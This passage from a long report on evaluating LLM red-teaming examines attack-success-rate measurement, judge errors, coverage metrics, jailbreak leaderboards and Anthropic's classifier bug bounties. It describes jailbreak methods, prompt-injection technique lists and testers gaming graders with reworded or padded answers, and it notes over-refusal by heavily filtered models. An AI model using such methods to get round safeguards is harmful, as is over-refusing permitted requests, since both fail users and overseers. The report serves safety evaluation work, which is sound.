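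### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

Suppose an attacker has two techniques. Technique A succeeds 30% of the time and technique B 20%. If the attacker uses A for a share q of its attempts, its expected success rate is

0.3q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.1q,

which is highest when q is 1. An attacker rewarded only for success should therefore abandon B, even though B exposes a second weakness that somebody else could use.

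The way such attackers learn can add to the problem. A common training method, GRPO, has the attacker write a group of attacks on the same goal and compares each result with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ.

Here r_i is 1 if attack i succeeds and 0 if it fails, r̄ is the group's mean and σ its standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes attacks with a positive A_i more likely. If every attack in the group fails, every A_i is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. The attacker therefore learns most from goals it can already reach sometimes, and it gets no reward for techniques it never tries.

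*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the narrowing directly in three runs, each of which trained an attacker and a defender against each other for 12 rounds. Tava converted the attacks into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and calculated how far apart the attacks on each goal were. By the end, this spread had fallen by 37% to 39%, while the attackers' first-attempt success rate against an unchanged copy of the defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. One family of attacks grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end.

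The size of the loss is uncertain. The attacks also got longer, which makes them look more alike on this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the estimated loss to between 28% and 32%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which can exaggerate the effect. There was no run with a fixed defender, so it is unclear whether competition between the two models caused the narrowing.

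### Ways to keep attacks varied

The simplest remedy is to penalise an attacker for drifting too far from its original behaviour, as Perez and colleagues did. Another is to reward it for differing from earlier attacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), such a reward slightly lowered success on familiar tasks and raised it on unfamiliar ones, but with some settings it made training collapse. Attackers can also exploit these rewards. Damianakis and Psounis cite work in which attackers increased their measured variety by changing capitalisation and adding irrelevant opening words.

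Early versions of GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks against a single defender, so OpenAI used several defenders with different weaknesses. The attacker then did better by identifying which weakness it faced. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders, attacks found on one did not always work on the others.

Rainbow Teaming, the method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searches for varied attacks using a grid, with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. It looks for a strong attack for every cell and compares attacks only within a cell, so it can keep a weaker attack even if another cell has a stronger one. But attacks in different cells can still have similar wording. When *OpenRT* (2026) compared many attack methods, Rainbow Teaming scored almost zero for diversity because it produced nearly identical prompts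 for different requests.

Google's ASPIRE (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two searchers. One explores untested combinations of consequence, attack method and environment, such as an inbox or a calendar. The other exploits promising results by confirming them and checking whether they extend to other combinations. Damianakis and Psounis report that when each kind of search ran alone, the exploiting search succeeded in more of its tests (45.5% versus 40.0%) but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 81 for the exploring search, so success rate alone doesn't show how much a search covers.

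A defence's effect on the success rate can be misleading in the same way. ASPIRE tested three defences. The one that lowered the success rate most removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

### What coverage figures count

Suppose testers list three failures of the maths tutor and three styles of attack, and make 20 attempts for each combination. The table shows how many succeed.

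| Failure | Asks once | Keeps asking | Claims to be a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the final answer | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Reveals another pupil's marks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Insults the pupil | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attack success rate is 12 in 180, or 6.7%. Coverage depends on what counts as covered. It is 100% if every cell the testers tried counts, 44% if only the four of nine cells where they succeeded count, and 100% if a failure counts once any attack has caused it. A cell with no successes in 20 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

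Now suppose the tutor can also read photographs of worksheets, and sometimes misdescribes how it did a sum. The grid has no column for instructions hidden in a photograph and no row for misdescribed methods. Adding both gives 16 cells, and the same tests reach only nine of them, or 56%. The tutor is no worse than before, but the tests covered all of the original grid without checking for one type of failure and one route of attack.

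Real coverage figures have the same ambiguities. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, uses nine categories of risk and 12 attack strategies, or 108 possible pairs. Its first 500 successful attacks covered every category and every strategy, but those that came from the agent's external environment covered only a little over 65 pairs.

AutoPI uses a finer list of 34 prompt injection techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques. Its broad search tries each sub-technique and then revises the attempts that failed. With a limit of 529 attempts per scenario, this search broke 42.9% of the AgentDojo scenarios using 31 techniques. Refining the benchmark's own attack under the same limit broke 67.0% using 20 techniques.

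This comparison favours the broad search partly by design, since the search generates its attacks from the same list used to count them. Damianakis and Psounis therefore compared equal numbers of successful attacks, and the broad search's lead over its best rival shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On embedding measures that don't use the list, that rival equalled or beat the broad search over the full set of scenarios, but fell behind on the subset that the fixed attack could not break.

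AutoPI counts a technique as covered only if it appears in a successful attack, so a robust target lowers the measured coverage. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the broad search covered nine techniques because it broke only six scenarios. Testers should report what they tried as well as what worked. ASPIRE's maps do this by marking combinations as confirmed, partly successful, failed or untested. He and colleagues do not treat a failed attempt as proof of security.

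Embedding distances can measure an attacker's spread without a list of techniques, but they cannot show how many techniques it still uses. At the end of Tava's experiment, two attackers had kept 64% and 62% of their original spread, yet one got 79% of its successes from a single family of attacks and the other only 32%.

### Searching within a budget

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, made coverage a condition of the search. Their system looks for a set of prompts with the highest total vulnerability score, subject to three limits. The set may contain at most 1,000 prompts, the prompts must differ enough from one another, and the set must reach a minimum coverage of

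C = (categories with at least one prompt above the detection threshold) / (all categories).

The six categories included leaks of private data, misuse of tools and deliberate underperformance. The minimum coverage was 0.8, so the search had to find failures in at least five of them.

The system found 47 validated vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. With the same number of queries, AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker, found 23, standard attack templates 18, three human experts 12, and randomly generated prompts 5. Only the experts and the random prompts missed a category altogether.

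With only the coverage requirement removed, the system still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in just two of the six categories. With only the diversity requirement removed, it found 39, in four categories. Removing only the cap on prompts raised the total to 52 but lowered the yield from 4.7 vulnerabilities per hundred prompts to 1.1.

These results are good evidence that a search needs an explicit coverage requirement, but weaker evidence that programs beat experts. Wei and colleagues designed their system around the same six categories they used to count everyone's findings, and nearly all their evidence comes from one fairly small model. Some findings are less serious than their labels suggest. For example, they counted realistic but invented personal details as a data leak. A category also counts as covered after a single success, so a search can cover all six without exploring any of them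 thoroughly.

### One message or a whole conversation

A grid of harms and attack styles can also leave out the form of the interaction, such as how many turns it lasts. Perez and colleagues had already generated whole conversations with Gopher and found that one offensive reply made further ones more likely, which a test that stops after the first reply cannot detect.

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks in total through conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table gives results for five of the models.

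| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

GPT-5.4 looks far more resistant than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but less resistant in conversations. For eight of the 15 models, the attack success rate differed by more than 15 percentage points between the two formats, in one direction or the other. A setting can matter as much as the format. Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attack success rate in conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%.

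Attack success rates for the Nova models were lower in the conversational test than in the single-prompt test, which shows that the tests differ in more than length. An attacker in a conversation could send the single prompt first and stop if it worked, so extra turns should not reduce overall success if the goals and scoring are the same. But the tests used different sets of attacks, and the conversational figure is a rate per attack, with almost five attacks in a typical conversation. The gaps between the two tests' results therefore reflect the choice of attacks and the way of counting as well as the effect of conversation.

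Conley and Chang also deliberately chose difficult prompts, relied on existing labels of success, and tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have. They calculated their margins of error as if every attack were independent, although attacks in the same conversation probably are not. Even so, a gap as large as GPT-5.4's is unlikely to be due to chance, and tests that used only single prompts would not have revealed it.

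## When attack success rates can be compared

The rule for adding up attempts can reverse a comparison between two systems as well as change a single rate. Suppose one tester reports that maths tutor A gave away the final answer on 30% of problems, and another reports 10% for tutor B. The first counted a problem as lost if any of ten conversations leaked the answer, but the second held only one conversation per problem. If every conversation with A has the same chance p of a leak, then

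1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.3,

so p is about 3.5%. In a single conversation, A leaks about a third as often as B.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons make this mistake or a related one. In their account, an attack success rate is an estimate of a probability, α, and like the survival rate in a drug trial, it matters because of what it implies for future cases. α depends on four choices: the threat model, the set of goals the attacker might have, the criterion for success, and the rule for combining attempts. With one attempt per goal, α is the chance that an attempt at a randomly drawn goal truly meets the criterion. When the best of K attempts counts, it is the chance that at least one of the K does.

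Two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate matching quantities and measure them validly. A drug trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail the first condition, however many patients it had. Neither condition matters to a red team that only wants to show that a failure is possible, but both matter to developers and buyers, who often compare models. Anthropic points out that when developers call a model "safer than its predecessor", they mean that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

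### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues first examine a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an early open model from Meta. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, which varies how the model samples its words, reported a success rate of 0.89 for that method and 0.31 for GCG, which optimises a string of characters added to the request. GCG produced one reply per request, after 500 steps of optimisation. Generation Exploitation produced 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

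If a single reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%.

So a method with a low chance of success on each attempt could still reach 0.89. A fairer test would have compared it with the best of 392 strings from GCG's 500 steps. The published figures don't show which method is stronger.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of sampling settings by drawing 49 replies per request under each setting from two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the output became more random.

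More randomness in a model's replies can raise the best-of-49 success rate without changing the rate for a single reply. Suppose that with little randomness, two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The success rate is 20%, whether the attacker takes one reply or 49. With more randomness, suppose the first two succeed 80% of the time and the other eight 5% of the time. The rate for one reply is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 94%, because repeated attempts now usually succeed on the eight hard requests too.

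In their third case, a large study gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request and compared them with a baseline that sent each unmodified request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, that baseline succeeded on 31% of the 160 requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times, with high randomness, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%.

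The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Still, most of the elaborate methods seem to have done worse than plain repetition. The 0.83 was measured on an old model and can't be used to predict results on current ones. Comparisons on current models still need an equal budget, so anyone who presents a new attack as an improvement should show that it beats the same number of plain repetitions.

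### Requests that break no rule

Many of the 160 requests were also harmless, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, though each was meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. In some categories, the models answered 80% to 94% of the requests without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated them as failures to enforce the policy.

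Harmless requests can even reverse a ranking. Suppose they make up 30% of a test. Model A gives in to 2% of the truly harmful requests and answers all the harmless ones, so its measured success rate is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 31.4%.

Model B complies with 10% of the harmful requests and refuses half the harmless ones. Its score of 22% makes it look safer than Model A, although it is five times as likely to comply with a harmful request.

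### How a judge's mistakes change a ranking

Even with good requests and equal budgets, the measured rate depends on the judge. A judge can record a success in two ways, by recognising a real one or by mistaking a failure for one. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly counts. For one attempt per goal, the expected success rate is

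E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Suppose testers make 1,000 attacks on each of two models, and 500 succeed against each. On the first model's replies, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so it counts 450 real successes and 150 false ones, for a measured attack success rate of 0.60. On the second model's replies, its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so it counts 380 real successes and 80 false ones, for a measured rate of 0.46. The judge makes 200 mistakes on each model, an accuracy of 0.8, yet the measured rates differ by 14 percentage points even though the models are equally vulnerable.

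A tester who knows both error rates for each model can undo the bias by solving for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Both models then score 0.5. This requires a hand-labelled sample of replies from each model, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's performance for each model separately.

False positives matter most for well-defended models. If the true attack success rate is 1%, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 will report a rate of about 5.9%, and most of the successes it reports will be false positives. Repeated attempts make this worse because each reply is another chance for a false positive. If a judge with an FPR of 1% checked 392 harmless replies and its errors were independent, it would label at least one of them a success 98% of the time.

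A judge's errors are likely to differ between models and between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe style of reply peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and other studies in which models favoured their own writing. Attacks that use meaningless strings may also make a model ramble in ways that a judge mistakes for compliance.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (November 2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge alone can change a result. They first reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Of these, 66 reported attack success rates, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or from whichever classifier they used.

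They then had eight judges from those papers score identical replies. The replies came from GCG attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with AdvBench's 520 requests for each model, and the first author labelled all 1,040 by hand. By those labels the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% to Llama 3, which is no meaningful difference. Six of the judges also put the models within a point of each other. The remaining two disagreed about which model was weaker:

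| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Only OpenAI Moderation's difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and most of that difference was an error. OpenAI Moderation scores the reply without the request, and it flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 of Llama 3's harmful replies to requests for misinformation.

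A judge can produce a plausible overall rate while flagging the wrong replies. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 of the 1,040 replies and humans flagged 48, but only 13 replies were on both lists.

Some disagreements arose because judges used different definitions of success. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged the story for violence and two others treated it as parody. Such a story counts as a successful attack if a judge checks only for refusals, but not if it requires plausible harm. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. With one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough but 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

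A second attack, which disables refusal inside the model, still scored far higher than GCG under every judge, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The study used one annotator and two small, old models, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But a difference of a few points under one judge is weak evidence, and Wan and colleagues sensibly suggest checking such comparisons with a second judge.

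### What a successful attack is worth

Two models with the same success rate can give an attacker very different amounts of help. Some jailbreaks make a model worse at its task, for example by forcing it to work through an encoded question, and researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it for Anthropic on five Claude models, using 28 jailbreaks and five multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

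When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 with the most thinking time lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, this version of Opus scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. A successful jailbreak of Opus is therefore more useful to an attacker, because Opus starts with a higher score and loses less of it.

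The tax was higher on tests that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the test with the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one with the least. In a preliminary trial on an agent task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%, so the small loss on multiple-choice questions may not extend to long tasks. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless advise developers not to count on the tax as a protection, which is reasonable because the loss shrank as the models improved.

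A plain success rate gives a useless answer and a dangerous one the same weight. The severity scale that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026 separates them, and it also grades capability gained, scope and ease of use, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

### FAR.AI's attempt at a fair comparison

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four models' safeguards. It avoids several of these problems by using the same attacks, goals, judges and rule for combining results on every model. The researchers combined 67 attack techniques, largely from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

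The goals were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Two outside experts rated each of the 180 more technical requests on whether it made sense and had an innocent use, in order to keep out requests that break no rule. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate and harmful questions overlap more.

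Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in stages:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They ran what was left on all 72 requests in the domain.

An attack counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 54 of the full set of 72 requests (75%). The early stages should screen out few of these attacks, since one with a true success rate of exactly 75% would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

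| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large for any of the problems discussed so far to plausibly explain. The gap between Grok and Gemini is less definite. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks in Grok, but the expert's attacks produced only 1.7 times as many.

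The dollar figures depend on how cost is defined. The $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who wants a single universal jailbreak, screens each candidate cheaply, and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred requests. For Grok in the cyber domain, the simple average is $24, the modelled cost is $206, and the cost without the cheap screening is $954. The models ranked in the same order under each definition, and as the threshold for a universal jailbreak varied between 60% and 90%.

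The $14,000 is a lower bound, which Timm and colleagues calculated with the rule of three for cases where the test found no universal attack. Grok and Gemini have the same bound in biology, where no attack was universal against any of the four models. The bound therefore reflects the size of the test, and a larger test that still found none would have produced a higher figure. It also comes from the model of the careful attacker, and is about 70 to 140 times Grok's costs under that model, which are $102 to $206 depending on the domain.

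In its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information in every domain tested. The technical results support a narrower claim, because the $58 is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

How much did the judges' errors matter? Three automated judges had to agree before an attack counted as a success, and Timm and colleagues compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 replies. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so they probably missed some universal jailbreaks too. The errors differed a little by model:

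| Model in the labelled sample | Failures wrongly counted | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 24.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | No real successes in the sample |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | No real successes in the sample |

At a true success rate of 0.5, these error rates give an expected measured rate of 0.40 for both Gemini and Grok, so the judges' errors would barely affect a comparison between those two. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only one of the four ranked models in the sample, which includes earlier versions of the other three. The error rates may also be somewhat too low, because reviewers rechecked only the replies where the human and automated verdicts disagreed, which can only increase agreement.

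For Claude and GPT, nobody knows what share of real successes the judges would miss. Missed successes are unlikely to overturn the ranking, because people found no real jailbreaks among 100 randomly chosen replies from each of the two earlier versions.

The ranking covers only attacks fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's replies, which they expect to work better against the strongest models but which cost far more to run. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They cite Zhu and colleagues' finding that the jailbreak tax disappears as models improve, but that evidence comes only from Claude models, and the successful attacks in this ranking were on Grok and Gemini. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor", not proof that a model is safe.

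### Scores that include over-refusal

FAR.AI's ranking does not measure whether robust models also refuse ordinary users' harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first. When testers sent 360 harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 without a jailbreak, its interface blocked all of them before the model could answer. That is good protection if the same filter lets through harmless questions, such as a chemistry student's, but Timm and colleagues did not test any.

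Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. A model's score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. Scale Labs, which developed FORTRESS, one of the five evaluations, observes that researchers often test over-refusal separately from jailbreaks, so the trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests is easy to miss.

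The weight given to each rate is a value judgement, and it can decide the ranking. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 96%. In a weighted average with two thirds of the weight on refusals, the second model scores higher, by 92.0% to 89.3%. With nine tenths on refusals, the first scores higher, by 96.1% to 90.6%. Readers who care about only one of the two rates can look at it separately.

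Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those have, and runs open models itself without safety classifiers. The conditions differ, but they fit the same threat model, a motivated attacker who can download an open model and leave out the filters. The comparison would be unfair to open models if it were used by a hospital that plans to run one behind its own filters.

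The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out subjects where the right answer is debatable. This reduces disagreement about what counts as a successful attack, but it also means that a high score is not evidence about bias or manipulation.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports another quantity, the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026 the figures for biological misuse were 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are consistent with a count of zero universal jailbreaks, because an attack can work occasionally without working on 75% of requests. Even a 2.9% rate may be high enough for a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 24 of them at that rate would give about an even chance of at least one break.

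### Repeating a result

Even a fair comparison can be hard to repeat. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three sources of uncertainty in its safety grades: the choice of prompts, the evaluator's errors, and variation in a system's replies to the same prompt. Testers can measure the last by resending the prompts. Timm and colleagues found that even the filters varied and could block a request on one run but let it through on the next.

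A company can update a hosted model or its filters without changing the model's name. If a second team then gets a different success rate, it can't easily tell whether the first team made a mistake or the system changed.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams, uses the pattern of answers across many test-takers to estimate the properties of each question and the underlying traits of each test-taker. They applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks, and showed that it can detect when a different model is answering behind the same interface. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score, so regular checks could require little testing.

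The judge may change too. Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o for four of their eight judges, and FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini for all three of its judges. Once the provider withdraws such a model, nobody else can repeat the scoring exactly.

Secrecy also prevents most readers from checking the results. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data, and FAR.AI withholds details of successful jailbreaks to avoid helping attackers. These are good reasons, and publishing the attacks would not fully solve the problem, because developers would patch them and later tests would produce lower rates. As a compromise, FAR.AI offers the unredacted version to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

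Good records let others check a result without running the attacks again. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough. They also found that papers often defined their success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the published code. The table lists what testers need to record so that others can find and correct the errors described above.

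| What to record | What it lets another team do |
|---|---|
| Model version, date, settings, system prompt and filters | Rebuild the same system, or notice that it has changed |
| Every goal, and the rule it breaks | Remove requests that break no rule |
| Every attempt in order, including failures | Calculate the success rate for a smaller budget |
| The full text of every reply | Score the replies with a different judge |
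| The judge's version, instructions, scores and cutoff | Repeat the scoring or move the cutoff |
| Hand-labelled replies from each model and attack | Estimate the judge's errors and correct for them |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data, from a test of over-refusal on 26 models, show why full replies are worth keeping. A simple program produced the released scores by searching for refusal phrases, but anyone who distrusts it can regrade the replies.

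Records of single attempts are just as useful. If a tester made n independent attempts at a request and c of them succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts, for any k up to n, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in 50 attempts, the estimate is 4% for one attempt and 36% for ten. Another team could then compare the result fairly with a test that allowed only ten attempts. If the log recorded only that the request "succeeded within 50 attempts", that comparison would be impossible. The formula does not work for an attacker who learns from each reply, because the order of the attempts then matters, and a fair comparison would need a new test with the smaller budget.

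## Expert red teams, bounties and public contests

Human attackers learn from the model's replies, borrow one another's ideas, and stop when they lose interest. Their results depend heavily on how the organiser runs the exercise, including what earns a prize.

### How an exercise runs

The organiser first chooses a threat model. Ten teachers could play the pupils who wanted answers from the maths tutor, but imitating someone who wants help with a weapon takes more skilled attackers, a list of forbidden questions that is safe to share, and a way to tell useful answers from vague ones.

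Anthropic faced these problems when it tested its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on artificial examples to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

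The testers received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system's design. They tried to find a universal jailbreak that would get all ten answered. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got answered. For most of the two-month programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. This feedback made the task easier than a real attack, because attackers without scientific training can't easily tell whether an answer is any good.

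Grading had four steps:

1. A helpful-only model answered each question.
2. A language model turned those answers into a checklist of key information.
3. A grading model counted how much of the checklist the jailbroken answer covered.
4. The answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the helpful-only model's average answer.

If the unprotected model usually covered eight items, for example, a jailbroken answer needed four.

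Staff then triage the reports, checking what each one shows. Anthropic's staff set aside 28 reports as not applicable. Another report looked like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a bug in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers, not a weakness in the classifiers themselves. Excluding it was fair in a test of the classifiers, though the bug would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

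After a fix, the organiser runs a regression test and then invites people to try again, because a patch may block one wording of an attack but not the underlying idea. Within a round, it helps to leave the system unchanged. In a later public demo, Anthropic kept the same classifiers throughout so that everyone attacked the same target. On a live service, it would have investigated suspicious users and updated the filters.

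### The crowd workers of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier exercise in which 324 American crowd workers, with no list of questions to follow, tried to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks. The workers didn't know which model they were talking to. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

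The models came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and in four types:

- a plain language model
- the same model with a prompt that showed it how to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a version that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two least harmful
- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of replies people prefer

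Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger. The version that picked from 16 replies was the hardest to attack overall, but often because it gave evasive answers.

Even the RLHF trend should be read with caution, because it appeared in scores from an automated harmlessness model, and RLHF had trained the assistants to do well on that kind of score. The workers' own ratings of how well their attacks succeeded showed no clear trend with model size.

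Ganguli and colleagues also had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations again. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker had a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised the kappa to 0.49, and leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised it to 0.55. If reviewers called half the attacks successful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that any two reviewers disagreed about more than a fifth of the attacks.

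Some of this disagreement was bound to happen, because Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Wan and colleagues wrote a rule before labelling began. For weapons or hacking, a reply counted if it gave the steps, even if they wouldn't work. Fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm. But labellers could still lack the knowledge to apply the rule. Wan and colleagues found that someone who can program may be able to judge whether code would work, yet accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

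### Repeated tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's ten-question bounty produced no universal jailbreak. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-score standard, and none contained answers to all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest, so a different list of questions could have given a quite different result.

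The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some testers reworded questions until they sounded innocent, and others obtained very long answers that earned points through length. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The prototype was robust, but it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.

The public demo, in February 2025, used eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same name as the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The automated grader made mistakes, sometimes by refusing to grade harmful material, but Anthropic found that correcting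 them would have changed only 0.26% of its verdicts. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later referred to one universal jailbreak from a "bug bounty program", which fits this demo and not the ten-question bounty.

Some critics objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the focus on the grounds that a complex weapons process has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They call this calculation illustrative, and it overstates the protection because an attacker might fill the gaps from textbooks.

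The next round of tests went some way towards meeting Willison's objection. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also counted "high-risk" jailbreaks, which answered at least six of eight questions at the half-score standard. They compared four defences:

| Defence | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
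| Earlier design, with separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
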